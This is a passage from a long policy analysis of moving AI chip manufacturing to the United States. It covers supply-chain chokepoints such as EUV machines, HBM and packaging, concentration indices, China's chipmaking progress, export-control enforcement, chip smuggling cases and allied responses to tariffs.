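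Micron's plans go further. It is building memory fabs in Boise, Idaho, and expected the first to produce wafers in mid-2027. It broke ground on a larger site in New York in January 2026 but does not expect output there until about 2030. Micron has also said it will bring HBM packaging to the United States, which would allow it to make the whole stack there.

But even if Micron moved all its HBM production to the United States, the country would make less than a fifth of the world's supply at today's market shares. A much larger share would require SK Hynix or Samsung to make memory dies in the country, and both have pledged huge new fabs in South Korea.

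### Machines, materials and servers

New US fabs still depend on imported machines. In a proclamation published in the Federal Register in January, Trump cited insufficient US capacity to make advanced lithography and etching tools. The shortfall in etching tools is partly because Lam Research, an American company, builds many of its machines in Malaysia. ASML assembles its EUV lithography machines in the Netherlands, although its San Diego subsidiary makes the light source.

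Some materials production has moved. GlobalWafers opened a plant in Sherman, Texas, in 2025 to make 300 mm silicon wafers, the size that leading-edge fabs use. Taiwanese chemical and gas suppliers have also followed TSMC to the United States. But McKinsey's *FDI fuels chip shift* describes reliance on global supply chains for raw materials and equipment as a critical factor for the industry.

Server assembly has been easier to move because it needs far less specialised machinery. The plants in Texas are already running, unlike the planned packaging and memory plants. But if the $143.2 billion of computer imports that Hsiao cites for half a year were mostly servers, foreign factories still assemble many of the machines that American data centres buy.

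### How much of its own chip supply the United States makes

Officials and industry groups give figures from under 2% to 50% for the US share of chip production, largely because they measure different things.

The proclamation's figure of about 10% of US needs covers all chips, from simple controllers in cars to AI processors. It includes only chips that the country "fully manufactures", which presumably excludes chips packaged abroad. Nvidia's Arizona processors would therefore not count, even though customs officials might treat them as American.

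The United States consumes about a quarter of the world's chips, so the chips it fully makes for itself amount to only 2.5% of world supply, if both figures use the same units. In a 2024 study, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) and Boston Consulting Group estimated that the US had about 10% of world fabrication capacity in 2022. Chips that US fabs sell to foreign customers or send abroad for packaging probably account for most of the difference.

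Lutnick uses a lower starting point. On December 6 he said that US-made chips would supply half of domestic consumption, up from under 2% when Trump took office, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Says U.S. Chip Output Will Cover Half of Domestic Demand* (2026). The 2% can't refer to all chips, because Lutnick's finding in the proclamation was 10%. It may refer to cutting-edge chips, which he had discussed two days earlier. A share below 2% is plausible for those, since TSMC's first Arizona fab had only just reached volume production in January 2025. Lutnick gave no date for the 50% and did not explain how he calculated it.

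Pollard and Brown cite an SIA estimate that the United States could reach at least 28% of advanced capacity. The 2024 study projected the same share for 2032, up from zero in 2022, counting only fabs that make logic chips below 10 nm. The 28% is a share of world capacity, so it can't be compared directly with Lutnick's 50%. If Americans used a quarter of the world's advanced chips, it would more than cover their needs. If they used three-quarters, roughly their share of GPU cluster performance in Epoch AI's data, it would cover only about 37% of those needs.

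If world output stayed at the 2026 level that Pollard and Brown's figures imply, reaching 28% would take about 290,000 wafers a month, 12 times what TSMC's first Arizona fab makes. Ten fabs of that size would produce 240,000, and Intel and Samsung would add more, but world output will also have grown by 2032. The projection therefore depends on companies finishing most of what they have pledged. It is also out of date because it predates TSMC's last two pledges and Intel's delay in Ohio.

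Taiwan's government expects a slower shift. In January 2026 Economic Affairs Minister Kung Ming-hsin projected that the United States would have 15% of the two countries' combined production capacity for chips at 5 nm and below in 2030, and 20% in 2036. He had a political reason to choose low figures, because many Taiwanese worry about losing the industry. But his 2030 figure is closer to what TSMC's construction schedule supports, since only its first two Arizona fabs have official production dates.

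McKinsey says that foreign investment could make the United States the second-largest producer of leading-edge chips by the early 2030s. This is consistent with either projection, because the United States would only have to overtake South Korea.

The table separates current production from projections, which assume that companies will complete unfinished plants. Few analysts have projected US shares for the other stages.

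| Stage | In the United States now | Around 2030 | Source of the projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips, fully made | About 10% of US needs | No projection | None |
| Leading-edge logic | 2.3% of world advanced wafers from TSMC's fab, plus Intel's output | 15% of combined US and Taiwanese capacity in 2030, or 28% of world capacity in 2032 | Kung; SIA and Boston Consulting Group |
| Advanced packaging for AI accelerators | Close to zero | Amkor plant due in 2028, TSMC plant by 2029 | Company plans; Pollard and Brown |
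| HBM | Close to zero | Packaging in Indiana from 2028; Micron's own share is 18% of the world market | Company plans; Counterpoint Research |
| EUV machines | No final assembly | No projection | None |
| Silicon wafers | Some production, including a new plant in Texas | No projection | None |
| AI server assembly | Plants running in Texas, share unknown | No projection | None |

New fabs will do little to raise the proclamation's 10% figure until US packaging plants open. If a company makes a million more dies in Arizona and packages them all in Taiwan, the US share of wafer production rises, but the number of chips fully manufactured in the US stays the same.

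## What makes a stage of production a chokepoint, and how relocation changes it

A country can control the supply of AI chips without making any. The Netherlands makes no AI processors, but every new leading-edge fab needs Dutch machines. The control Washington gains from relocation therefore depends less on the US share of world output than on which stages move and whether the stages left abroad are chokepoints.

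### Three tests for a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a stage of production that few suppliers control, that buyers cannot bypass, and that takes years to replace. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how such stages arise. Businesses looking for efficiency tend to build networks in which most traffic passes through a few hubs. A government with authority over a hub can then use it against other countries, although nobody built it for that purpose.

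Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment messages between banks. European and American banks set it up in 1973 to replace slow and insecure telegrams. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. The United States and its allies could isolate a country's banks by cutting them off.

Farrell and Newman argue that hubs are hard to displace because a challenger has to persuade many users to switch at once. TSMC's customers could leave one at a time, but TSMC is still hard to displace because each customer would need about five years to switch.

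EUV lithography passes all three tests. ASML is the only supplier. Chipmakers can print fine circuits with older machines only by exposing a layer several times, which is slower and costs more. Epoch AI does not expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Server assembly is at the other extreme, because several companies do it and it has proved easier to move.

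HBM falls somewhere in between. It has only three large suppliers, but the Chinese company Huawei has found a way to partly do without it. Epoch AI estimates that half of the 1.5 million AI chips Huawei will produce in 2026 will use a slower kind of memory. Huawei designed those chips to process the user's prompt, where slow memory does less harm, and they are much worse at generating the answer.

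High concentration alone does not make a chokepoint. China makes nearly all the world's gallium, but Akimitsu points out that the ore aluminium companies already process contains traces of the metal. Western refineries handle about a third of the world's alumina and recover almost none of the gallium in it. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium because Chinese supplies were cheaper. A company could restart production by adding equipment to an existing refinery, which should be much quicker than building a rival to ASML.

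Akimitsu also distinguishes losing an input from paying more for it. If an input makes up 1% of a product's cost, doubling its price raises the cost by about 1%. Gallium's share of a chip's cost is negligible, so China gains little leverage by raising its price and has to withhold it instead. Memory makes up 63% of an accelerator's component cost, so a 10% rise in its price adds about 6% to that cost. A government that hosts memory plants could therefore hurt buyers with a tax as well as with a ban.

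### Denial and surveillance

A government can use a hub to deny others access or to watch what they do. Farrell and Newman call denial the "chokepoint effect" and surveillance the "panopticon effect", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards could observe every inmate. Before the First World War, so much of the world's trade, finance and insurance passed through London that British military planners could follow the movement of strategic goods. They also planned to use London's position to disrupt their enemies' economies.

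A state may have one of these powers and lack the other. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States can obtain data from American internet companies without its allies' consent, but lacks domestic institutions for cutting other countries off from the internet. With SWIFT, it can do both if its allies agree. A government needs the right laws and agencies to make much use of its authority over a hub.

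For AI chips, denial means forbidding a foundry to supply a customer, and surveillance means reading the foundry's records to learn who ordered how many chips. Export controls rely mostly on denial, while monitoring agreements rely on surveillance.

### Firms, sites and jurisdictions

Chipmaking can be concentrated in a few firms, at a few sites, or under the authority of a few governments, and relocation affects each kind of concentration differently. Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares. One supplier with the whole market gives an index of 1, and four equal suppliers give 0.25. US antitrust agencies multiply the index by 10,000 and treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800 on that scale.

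Suppose a Taiwanese company makes 90% of the world's leading-edge chips at three equal sites in Taiwan, and a South Korean company makes the other 10% at one site in South Korea. Taiwan's share squared is 0.81 and South Korea's is 0.01, so the index by country is 0.82. If the Taiwanese company moves one site's production to Arizona, Taiwan's share becomes 60%, the United States' 30% and South Korea's stays at 10%. The index falls to 0.46 (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01).

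| Concentration by | Shares before | Shares after | Index before | Index after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 90, 10 | 90, 10 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Site | 30, 30, 30, 10 | 30, 30, 30, 10 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Country | 90, 10 | 60, 30, 10 | 0.82 | 0.46 |

The move would not change market concentration or the number of sites to inspect, but diplomats would have to deal with three governments instead of two. In reality, TSMC is adding fabs in Taiwan as well as Arizona, so the number of sites is also rising.

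The 30% share is also generous. Counting only Taiwan and the United States, Taiwan's government projects a US share of 15% in 2030 and 20% in 2036, which would give indexes of 0.75 and 0.68.

The HBM market is much more concentrated when measured by country than by firm. Counterpoint Research's figures for the second quarter of 2026 give an index of 0.39 by firm but 0.72 by the firms' home country, because two of the three large suppliers are South Korean. Akimitsu finds an even wider gap among the developers of leading AI models, whose index on the 10,000-point scale is about 500 by firm and over 5,000 by country.

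Counting plants by country has its own limit, because more than one government can have power over the same plant. Taiwan can refuse to let TSMC take its newest processes to Arizona, and US export rules already apply to chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

### Stages in series and in parallel

Two plants that do the same job are in parallel, so one can keep running if the other stops. Chipmaking has many stages in series, which depend on one another, so the slowest stage sets the output of the whole chain. Chipmaking can involve more than a thousand process steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*. Losing one input can stop production even when a company has all the others.

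A blocking state is a country that can stop the output of finished AI chips by withholding the stage it hosts. Suppose fabrication and packaging can each handle 100 chips a month, 90 in Taiwan and 10 in other countries. If Taiwan withholds all its capacity, output falls to 10 chips a month.

Now suppose that 30 units of fabrication move to Arizona, but packaging stays where it is. If Taiwan withholds everything, the remaining fabs can make 40 chips, but the remaining packaging plants can finish only 10, so output falls to 10, as before. Output is 40 only if 30 units of packaging also move.

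This example roughly describes the next two or three years, because processors from TSMC's Arizona fab still go to Taiwan for packaging. Fabrication in a second country ends Taiwan's sole veto over that stage, but Taiwan keeps its veto over finished accelerators until US packaging plants open, probably in 2028 and 2029. The example may understate Taiwan's power, because it assumes that any packaging plant can handle any die. A customer may have to redesign its accelerator before it can use a different plant.

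The Netherlands keeps its veto wherever the fabs are, because every leading-edge fab needs EUV machines and no other country assembles them. A Dutch ban would first stop companies from building new fabs, since machines already in fabs would keep working for a while. Existing fabs would be affected later, as they ran out of spare parts and ASML's engineers stopped coming. American fabs that are still waiting for their machines are more exposed to a ban than finished ones in Taiwan, so relocation will increase US dependence on the Netherlands for some years.

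The Dutch veto over EUV machines is also partly American and German, because the light source comes from San Diego and Carl Zeiss makes the mirrors in Germany. Either government could stop production of new machines by withholding its country's part.

| State | What it hosts | Power in December 2026 | Power once US fabs and packaging plants run at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Most leading-edge fabrication and advanced packaging | Can stop nearly all output | Can cut output sharply |
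| Netherlands | All final assembly of EUV machines | Can stop new fabs, and existing ones over time | Unchanged |
| Germany | Mirrors for EUV machines | Can stop new EUV machines | Unchanged |
| United States | Light source for EUV machines, much of the design software | Can stop new EUV machines | Can also withhold what its own plants make |
| South Korea | Memory dies for about four-fifths of HBM | Can cut most output | Slightly less, if Micron makes HBM in the United States |
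| China | 99% of primary gallium | Uncertain | Unchanged |

China's position is uncertain because it has not fully tested its power. After it banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024, the price outside China rose sharply, but the ban did not target chipmakers in Taiwan, which make most AI processors.

### Does relocation strengthen US control?

The argument that relocation gives the United States more control over AI compute has four premises: advanced chipmaking is moving there; the US government can direct a plant at home more reliably than one abroad; the new plants could keep working without other countries' cooperation; and no other country will build enough capacity to cancel the gain.

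Chipmaking is moving to the United States, but slowly. Even the most optimistic projection puts the US share of world capacity at only 28% in 2032. Any authority the United States gains by hosting plants will therefore apply to a minority of chips for at least the next several years.

A host government can send inspectors, demand records and stop shipments without asking any other government. But the United States already restricts what TSMC may make in Taiwan for Chinese customers, so moving a fab to Arizona adds less control than it seems to. The extra authority would matter most if Taiwan stopped cooperating, but it would not be enough then, because a buyer refused by fabs in one country could turn to fabs in another. In the example, if the United States refused to supply a customer after relocation and the other two hosts did not, the customer could still buy from fabs with 70% of the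 world's capacity.

Relocating production to Arizona does not add a foreign government that Washington has to persuade, as a move to a fourth country would. But Washington still has to persuade Taiwan as long as Taiwan has a large share of production.

The claim that American plants could keep working alone is the weakest of the four. They need Dutch machines, South Korean memory and, for now, Taiwanese packaging. They also depend on TSMC, which can decide which process to install in its American plants and which engineers to send there. Taiwan's government can refuse to let TSMC take its next process abroad. Washington could seize an Arizona fab in an emergency but would still lack the knowledge to upgrade it.

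Relocation helps protect American buyers from being cut off, but it gives the United States little more power to cut off others. Once packaging has moved as well, a war or blockade that stopped all production in Taiwan would leave 40 chips a month in the example instead of 10, and 30 of them would come from US plants.

Relocation also affects surveillance. In the example, the United States would have direct access to records for 30% of the world's leading-edge chips instead of none, while records in Taiwan would cover 60% instead of 90%. A complete count would require the cooperation of three governments. ASML could still provide a useful check, because it knows where it has sent every EUV machine and therefore where nearly all the leading-edge fabs are.

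### Capacity that other countries are building

Countries that depend on another country's hub have a reason to build their own. Farrell and Newman give the example of Germany, which responded to Britain's hold on submarine telegraph cables by trying to develop wireless. If the United States used tariffs to bring more of the world's chipmaking onto its soil, even its allies might respond in a similar way.

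Allied governments are supporting new fabs, but they began doing so before the current tariffs. Japan has subsidised TSMC's plant in Kumamoto and backs Rapidus, a new company that has aimed to start 2 nm production in Hokkaido in 2027. The European Union adopted a chip law in 2023 with the goal of making a fifth of the world's chips by 2030. TSMC's plant in Dresden, Germany, will make older kinds of chip for cars and industry, but Intel already uses EUV machines in Ireland to make advanced processors. South Korea is backing the new fabs in its south-west that have drawn US tariff threats.

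Most of these projects are responses to the chip shortages of 2020–2022 and the risk of war over Taiwan, so US policy does not explain all of them. McKinsey finds that the United States attracted more announced foreign investment in new chip plants than any other country in 2022–25, mainly from South Korean and Taiwanese companies.

If the allied projects succeed, though, they will reduce concentration further. Suppose the shares in the earlier example became 50% for Taiwan, 25% for the United States, 10% each for South Korea and Japan, and 5% for the EU. The index by country would fall from 0.46 to 0.34, about the same as for three equal hosts. Five governments would then have to agree to refuse a customer. Most of the new fabs would still need EUV machines, so the Netherlands would keep its veto.

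### China's domestic chipmaking

Chinese companies are building a complete supply chain parallel to the one the allies control. They make more chips every year, but the gap in computing power remains very large. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. Measured in equivalents of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip, Huawei's output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, so Huawei produces just under 4% as much computing power. The upper end of Epoch AI's range is 6%.

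The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches a similar result from assumptions deliberately generous to Huawei. Even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, its output as a share of Nvidia's would fall from 4% to 2%, because Nvidia is growing faster.

#### Memory first, then lithography

HBM is the main limit on Huawei's production. Of the 750,000 Huawei chips in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate that use HBM, only about 240,000 rely on Chinese suppliers. The rest use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

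That estimate barely improves even though Chinese memory production is growing fast, because the lack of EUV machines becomes the main limit as Chinese companies solve the memory problem. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73 times to 11 times between 2026 and 2028, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of that memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying 11 by 9 would put Nvidia about 99 times ahead in total computing power in 2028.

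Epoch AI estimates that SMIC, the foundry that makes most of Huawei's newer processors, will be limited to 5 nm-class transistor density until at least the end of the decade. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. Huawei plans to compensate by stacking layers of logic, but its first AI chip with stacked logic is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's.

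SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecasts that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below will rise from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The 2025 figure is about two and a half times the capacity of TSMC's first Arizona fab, though SMIC's process is less advanced. SemiAnalysis thinks this is ample for Huawei, but it may not be enough for other chipmakers. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, describe SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate constraint than chip design. Both assessments could be right if Huawei gets most of the wafers.

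#### Recent progress

News from China since the summer has been better than these forecasts suggest. Huawei has brought forward its next AI chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to the first quarter of 2027, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. An earlier launch will not add much output if there is too little memory for the chips. CXMT, the main Chinese memory maker, could help supply it. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) reports that CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion), seven times that of a year earlier. Part of that increase came from higher memory prices, and the figure does not separate HBM from ordinary memory.

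SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter. Ma (2026) reports in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* that Chinese customers accounted for 90.8% of it. SMIC therefore offers other countries little alternative to TSMC so far.

There is a similar gap in data centres. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site holds the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, in two older models of Huawei chip. One of these is the Ascend 910C, and a teardown of that chip found processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Even this flagship Chinese site therefore probably depends partly on the supply chain that the United States and its allies control.

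Taiwan or the Netherlands could halt almost all of the world's AI chip production by stopping the allied supply chain, but neither could halt China's, which is very small by comparison.

### Is a move among allies the diffusion that researchers fear?

Two papers from 2026 treat concentrated manufacturing as a condition of compute governance. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development before they decide that they need to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of catastrophic risks from AI. Under the regime Barnett has in mind, states would ban the largest training runs and keep AI chips in monitored data centres. The regime would fail if inspectors could not track new chips, which they can do now because a few fabs make nearly all of them. Barnett calls this concentration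 a "governance asset" that governments should preserve.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the hardware features a treaty would require, such as a tamper-resistant meter on each chip. Getting enough of the new chips into use would take another four years. If the work had begun in 2026, the features would be in wide use between about 2031 and 2034. Governments could make chipmakers adopt them only while manufacturing stayed concentrated, but under Epoch AI's forecast, Chinese lithography machines could arrive at some point after 2030.

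The tracking scheme in *How to Catch a GPU* likewise assumes that no other company packages chips on a scale comparable to TSMC's, and that nobody could hide a fab capable of making frontier AI chips.

TSMC's move to Arizona does not look like the diffusion these researchers describe. Ansari's example of lost concentration is China's effort to become self-sufficient. Barnett's minimum condition is that governments let chipmaking equipment spread only to jurisdictions "likely to comply with some future verification regime". That standard would allow a new fab in Japan or Germany but not in a country that refused inspections, whichever company owned it.

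The same standard applies to the United States. Barnett warns that states may refuse international verification, especially at military sites. If the United States moved a large share of chipmaking onto its own soil and then kept foreign inspectors out, it would damage a monitoring regime as much as a fab in a hostile state would, because the fab's location would matter less than the host's willingness to allow inspections.

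Spreading production across countries makes inspection harder, even when the host countries are willing to cooperate. Barnett notes that a narrower supply chain leaves inspectors with fewer facilities to monitor, but TSMC is adding plants in Taiwan and abroad, mostly to meet demand for AI chips. A company that duplicates its fabs and packaging plants on two continents also creates another border for dies to cross, and inspectors have to reconcile the records on both sides. Taiwan once kept all of these records, but the United States now keeps some of them.

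## What export controls gain and lose when chips are made in the United States

A company that makes advanced AI chips for a Chinese customer needs a US licence whether its fab is in Taiwan or Arizona. Moving the fab therefore changes little about what US export controls forbid, but it changes how officials can enforce them. The tariffs that encourage the move may also affect the foreign governments whose help those officials need.

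### Two legal routes to the same chip

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls. It has direct jurisdiction over goods in the United States, goods leaving the country, and American-made goods anywhere in the world. If Intel sells an Arizona-made chip to a German company, US rules still apply when the German company resells it to a buyer in Dubai.

For chips made abroad, BIS relies on the foreign direct product rule, which extends export controls to foreign goods made with US technology or equipment. The version for AI chips applies if all of these are true:

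- The chip is fast enough, which usually means a total processing performance of at least 4,800.
- Certain US technology, software or machines went into making it.
- It is going to China or another restricted country, or to a company with its headquarters in one.

Nearly every advanced chip meets the condition on US technology, because fabs everywhere use machines from American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research. In 2020, when TSMC had no advanced fab in the United States, the first Trump administration used an earlier version of the rule to stop the company from supplying Huawei.

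#### A foundry order in Taiwan

Suppose a chip designer in Singapore orders 5,000 wafers from TSMC in Taiwan at $20,000 each, and a blacklisted Chinese company is secretly behind the order. If TSMC discovers this, it has to apply for a licence, which BIS would almost certainly refuse. If TSMC believes the designer's false paperwork, the wafers leave the fab before any American official hears of them. BIS could later fine TSMC up to $200 million, twice the value of the order, but its agents could not search the fab or seize the remaining wafers unless Taiwan's government agreed.

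In October 2024 TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI chip and found a TSMC die inside. The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that denied doing business with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and informed the US government. Researchers later estimated that TSMC had made two to three million of these dies. Huawei's newer chips use two dies each, so they were enough for at least a million chips, more than the 800,000 that Epoch AI estimates Huawei made in 2025.

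#### The same order in Arizona

In Arizona, BIS would not have to show that a chip was made with US machines. Its agents could visit the fab, courts could enforce their subpoenas for order books and emails, and customs officers could stop the wafers at the airport. But a customer could give TSMC the same false paperwork in Phoenix as in Taiwan, and inspectors would need a reason to look at that customer rather than any other. In the Huawei case, the reason came from a teardown of the finished chip.

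The dies would also soon leave the country, because TSMC has to send them to Taiwan for packaging until US packaging plants open. The finished accelerators would ship to customers from there. BIS keeps direct jurisdiction over American goods after export, but it might treat the packaged accelerator as a foreign product containing an American part. BIS would then have jurisdiction over a sale to China based on US content only if the controlled content exceeded 25% of the product's value. An Arizona die worth $666 is about 2% of a $30,000 accelerator, so BIS would have to rely on the foreign direct product rule.

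| | Fab in Taiwan | Fab in Arizona |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Foreign direct product rule | Direct jurisdiction over the die; possibly not over an accelerator packaged abroad |
| Inspection | Needs Taiwan's consent | BIS agents can go themselves |
| Records | TSMC supplies them on request, or Taiwan helps | US courts can enforce a subpoena |
| Seizure | Taiwan's authorities | US agents, at the fab or the border |
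| New restrictions | Apply at once, but Taiwan may object | Apply at once, with no foreign government involved |
| Checking who the customer is | TSMC | TSMC |

The extra powers that come with making chips in the United States matter less while TSMC and Taiwan cooperate. In November 2024 the US Commerce Department sent TSMC a letter ordering it to stop making certain advanced chips for Chinese customers, and TSMC complied within days at its plants in Taiwan. TSMC depends on American machines, and most of its revenue comes from American customers. Its Arizona plants give Washington more leverage, because a US court can reach them if TSMC breaks the rules in Taiwan.

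Better customer checks would do more to stop an order like Sophgo's. In January 2025 the Biden administration told foundries to presume that an advanced logic die is a restricted AI chip unless an approved designer ordered it or a trusted packager confirms that the finished chip has too few transistors to be one. The rule applies to foundries in either country, but BIS has to enforce it. According to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*, a member of the House has had to ask the government to enforce a Biden-era rule on customer checks, apparently this one.

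The United States can also gain direct jurisdiction over chips made abroad without moving a fab. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* (2026), US policy on licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China requires independent testing in the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through US territory on the way.

### Diversion after the sale

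The Sophgo order may be the largest known leak, but most cases revealed since involve finished accelerators. Nvidia or a server maker sells them lawfully to a company in a permitted country, and that company or a later buyer sends them to China.

Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, cited NBC as reporting that in March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally transferring $2.5 billion of American servers and AI technology to China. If two-thirds of that sum was for accelerators at $30,000 each, the case covers about 56,000 of them. Even if each was no faster than Nvidia's 2022 H100, together they would equal about 6% of the computing power Epoch AI expects from Huawei's 2026 output.

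Seizures recover only some of the chips that are smuggled out. In December 2025 the Justice Department described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. Workers in US warehouses had relabeled some of them. Investigators seized more than $50 million of chips and cash, about a third of the total. The chips had been in the United States, under direct US jurisdiction, yet many probably still got out.

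US officials also suspect Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner, of helping China obtain restricted chips, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down in November after reports of a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Huang acknowledged to senators on December 3 that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

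An Arizona fab would do little to help BIS track chips after they leave the factory. BIS could learn from the fab's records how many dies TSMC made and for whom, but it would still have to trace the chips through packagers, server makers and resellers. Barnett considers new chips considerably easier to track than chips that companies have already sold, and notes that smuggled chips may leave no formal records.

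Chinese companies can also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting computing power in data centres abroad. They can do this whether TSMC made the chips in the United States or elsewhere. BIS has generally treated such rentals as a service rather than an export of the chip. The Korea Times reports that Chinese AI companies are now trying to rent more Nvidia capacity outside China because they fear Washington will restrict such rentals.

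Commerce also has to be willing to use its powers. In June it closed a loophole that could have let advanced chips reach countries under a US arms embargo through third countries, according to Sputnik. But Mollenkamp (2026) reports in *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* that lawmakers have criticised Lutnick because the administration has refused to add dozens of Chinese companies to a key trade blacklist. They also want more oversight of how his department handles export policy. Adding a company to the list would restrict its purchases from fabs in both Taiwan and Arizona.

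### Why the controls need allies

Controls on finished chips would achieve little in the long run if China could buy the machines to make its own. American, Dutch and Japanese companies make most of the important machines. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own export licence requirements for advanced chipmaking equipment in 2023. When BIS applied the foreign direct product rule to more of this equipment in December 2024, it exempted both countries because their governments were already controlling similar goods.

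The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. The current dispute is mainly about immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type that projects light through a film of water. SMIC uses immersion DUV machines to make its 7 nm chips. ASML has sold many of them to Chinese companies, and the machines need regular maintenance.

A US bill, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales of immersion DUV machines to China and support for those already there, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access*. It would give allies 150 days to bring their own controls into line. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. Negotiators in Congress have since softened the bill by replacing a ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement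 that ASML get US permission.

The Dutch government has called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). It argues that Dutch officials, not American ones, should decide what Dutch companies may export. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has likewise said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation.

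#### Korean plants in China

South Korea's position is different because its companies own plants in China. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian. Both need US licences to bring in American machines. In August 2025 Commerce announced that their standing permission would end at the close of the year. In December it approved annual licences for 2026 instead, so the companies need new ones for 2027.

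The yearly renewal gives Washington leverage over South Korea, but using it would be risky because refusing to renew would hurt the two companies that make most of the world's HBM, which American accelerators need. Commerce announced the change while the two governments were still negotiating a trade deal, so the licences and the tariffs were at least part of the same relationship, whether or not anyone traded one for the other.

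### Do tariffs weaken allied cooperation?

Allies may keep helping a government that taxes their exports, at least for a while. In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), the political scientist Daniel Drezner argues that allies concede to economic pressure more readily than rivals do. Conceding to a rival is risky because the rival may use what it gains in a later conflict, and because one concession invites further demands. Allies expect fewer conflicts with each other, so they give these risks less weight.

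Governments are most eager to use economic pressure against rivals, even though it works worst on them. For example, Drezner contrasts successful US pressure on South Korea in the 1970s to give up technology for making nuclear weapons with the much more difficult effort to restrain North Korea in the 1990s.

Suppose that refusing a US demand on chipmaking machines would cost the Netherlands $10 billion in lost trade, while accepting it would cost $9 billion in lost sales to China. The Dutch government should accept. But if accepting makes another demand more likely, and the Dutch expect that to cost them $3 billion, accepting would cost $12 billion in total and they should refuse. An ally that expects repeated pressure will start to take future demands into account, as a rival does, so tariffs could win concessions now and make later ones harder to get.

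So far the allies have not loosened their controls in response to tariffs. If anything, they tightened them in 2025:

- The Netherlands extended its licensing to more measuring and inspection equipment in April.
- Japan widened its own control list in May.
- Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its export blacklist in June, two months after Trump had announced a 32% tariff on Taiwanese goods.
- The EU agreed in its August joint statement with Washington to work towards technology security requirements in line with American ones.

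This is only moderate evidence for Drezner's argument. The Dutch and Japanese governments had prepared their measures by January 2025, before the tariffs. Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence and may have had little choice. The EU's promise fits the argument best, because it came in the same document as the tariff terms, but it was a statement of intent. No one can tell how much further the allies would have gone without the tariffs.

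Dutch resistance to the MATCH Act is not strong evidence for the opposite view either. The Dutch government was already reluctant in 2024, when the Biden administration pressed it to restrict the servicing of machines in China. It now objects to an American law that would override Dutch decisions. Tariffs may have made the dispute more bitter, but it would probably have happened without them.

A more definite drawback is that Washington can use the same tariff relief only once. It has already offered some to South Korea, Taiwan and Japan in exchange for large investments, according to Perkins Coie's *Presidential Action on Semiconductors and Critical Minerals Under Section 232*. If American negotiators use most of this relief to get fabs, they have less to offer for stricter controls on machines, which may do more to limit China's AI chips. The earlier examples suggest that TSMC's fabs add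 only modestly to US power to deny others chips, whereas a Dutch refusal to service DUV machines could reduce SMIC's output directly.

### China's mineral controls

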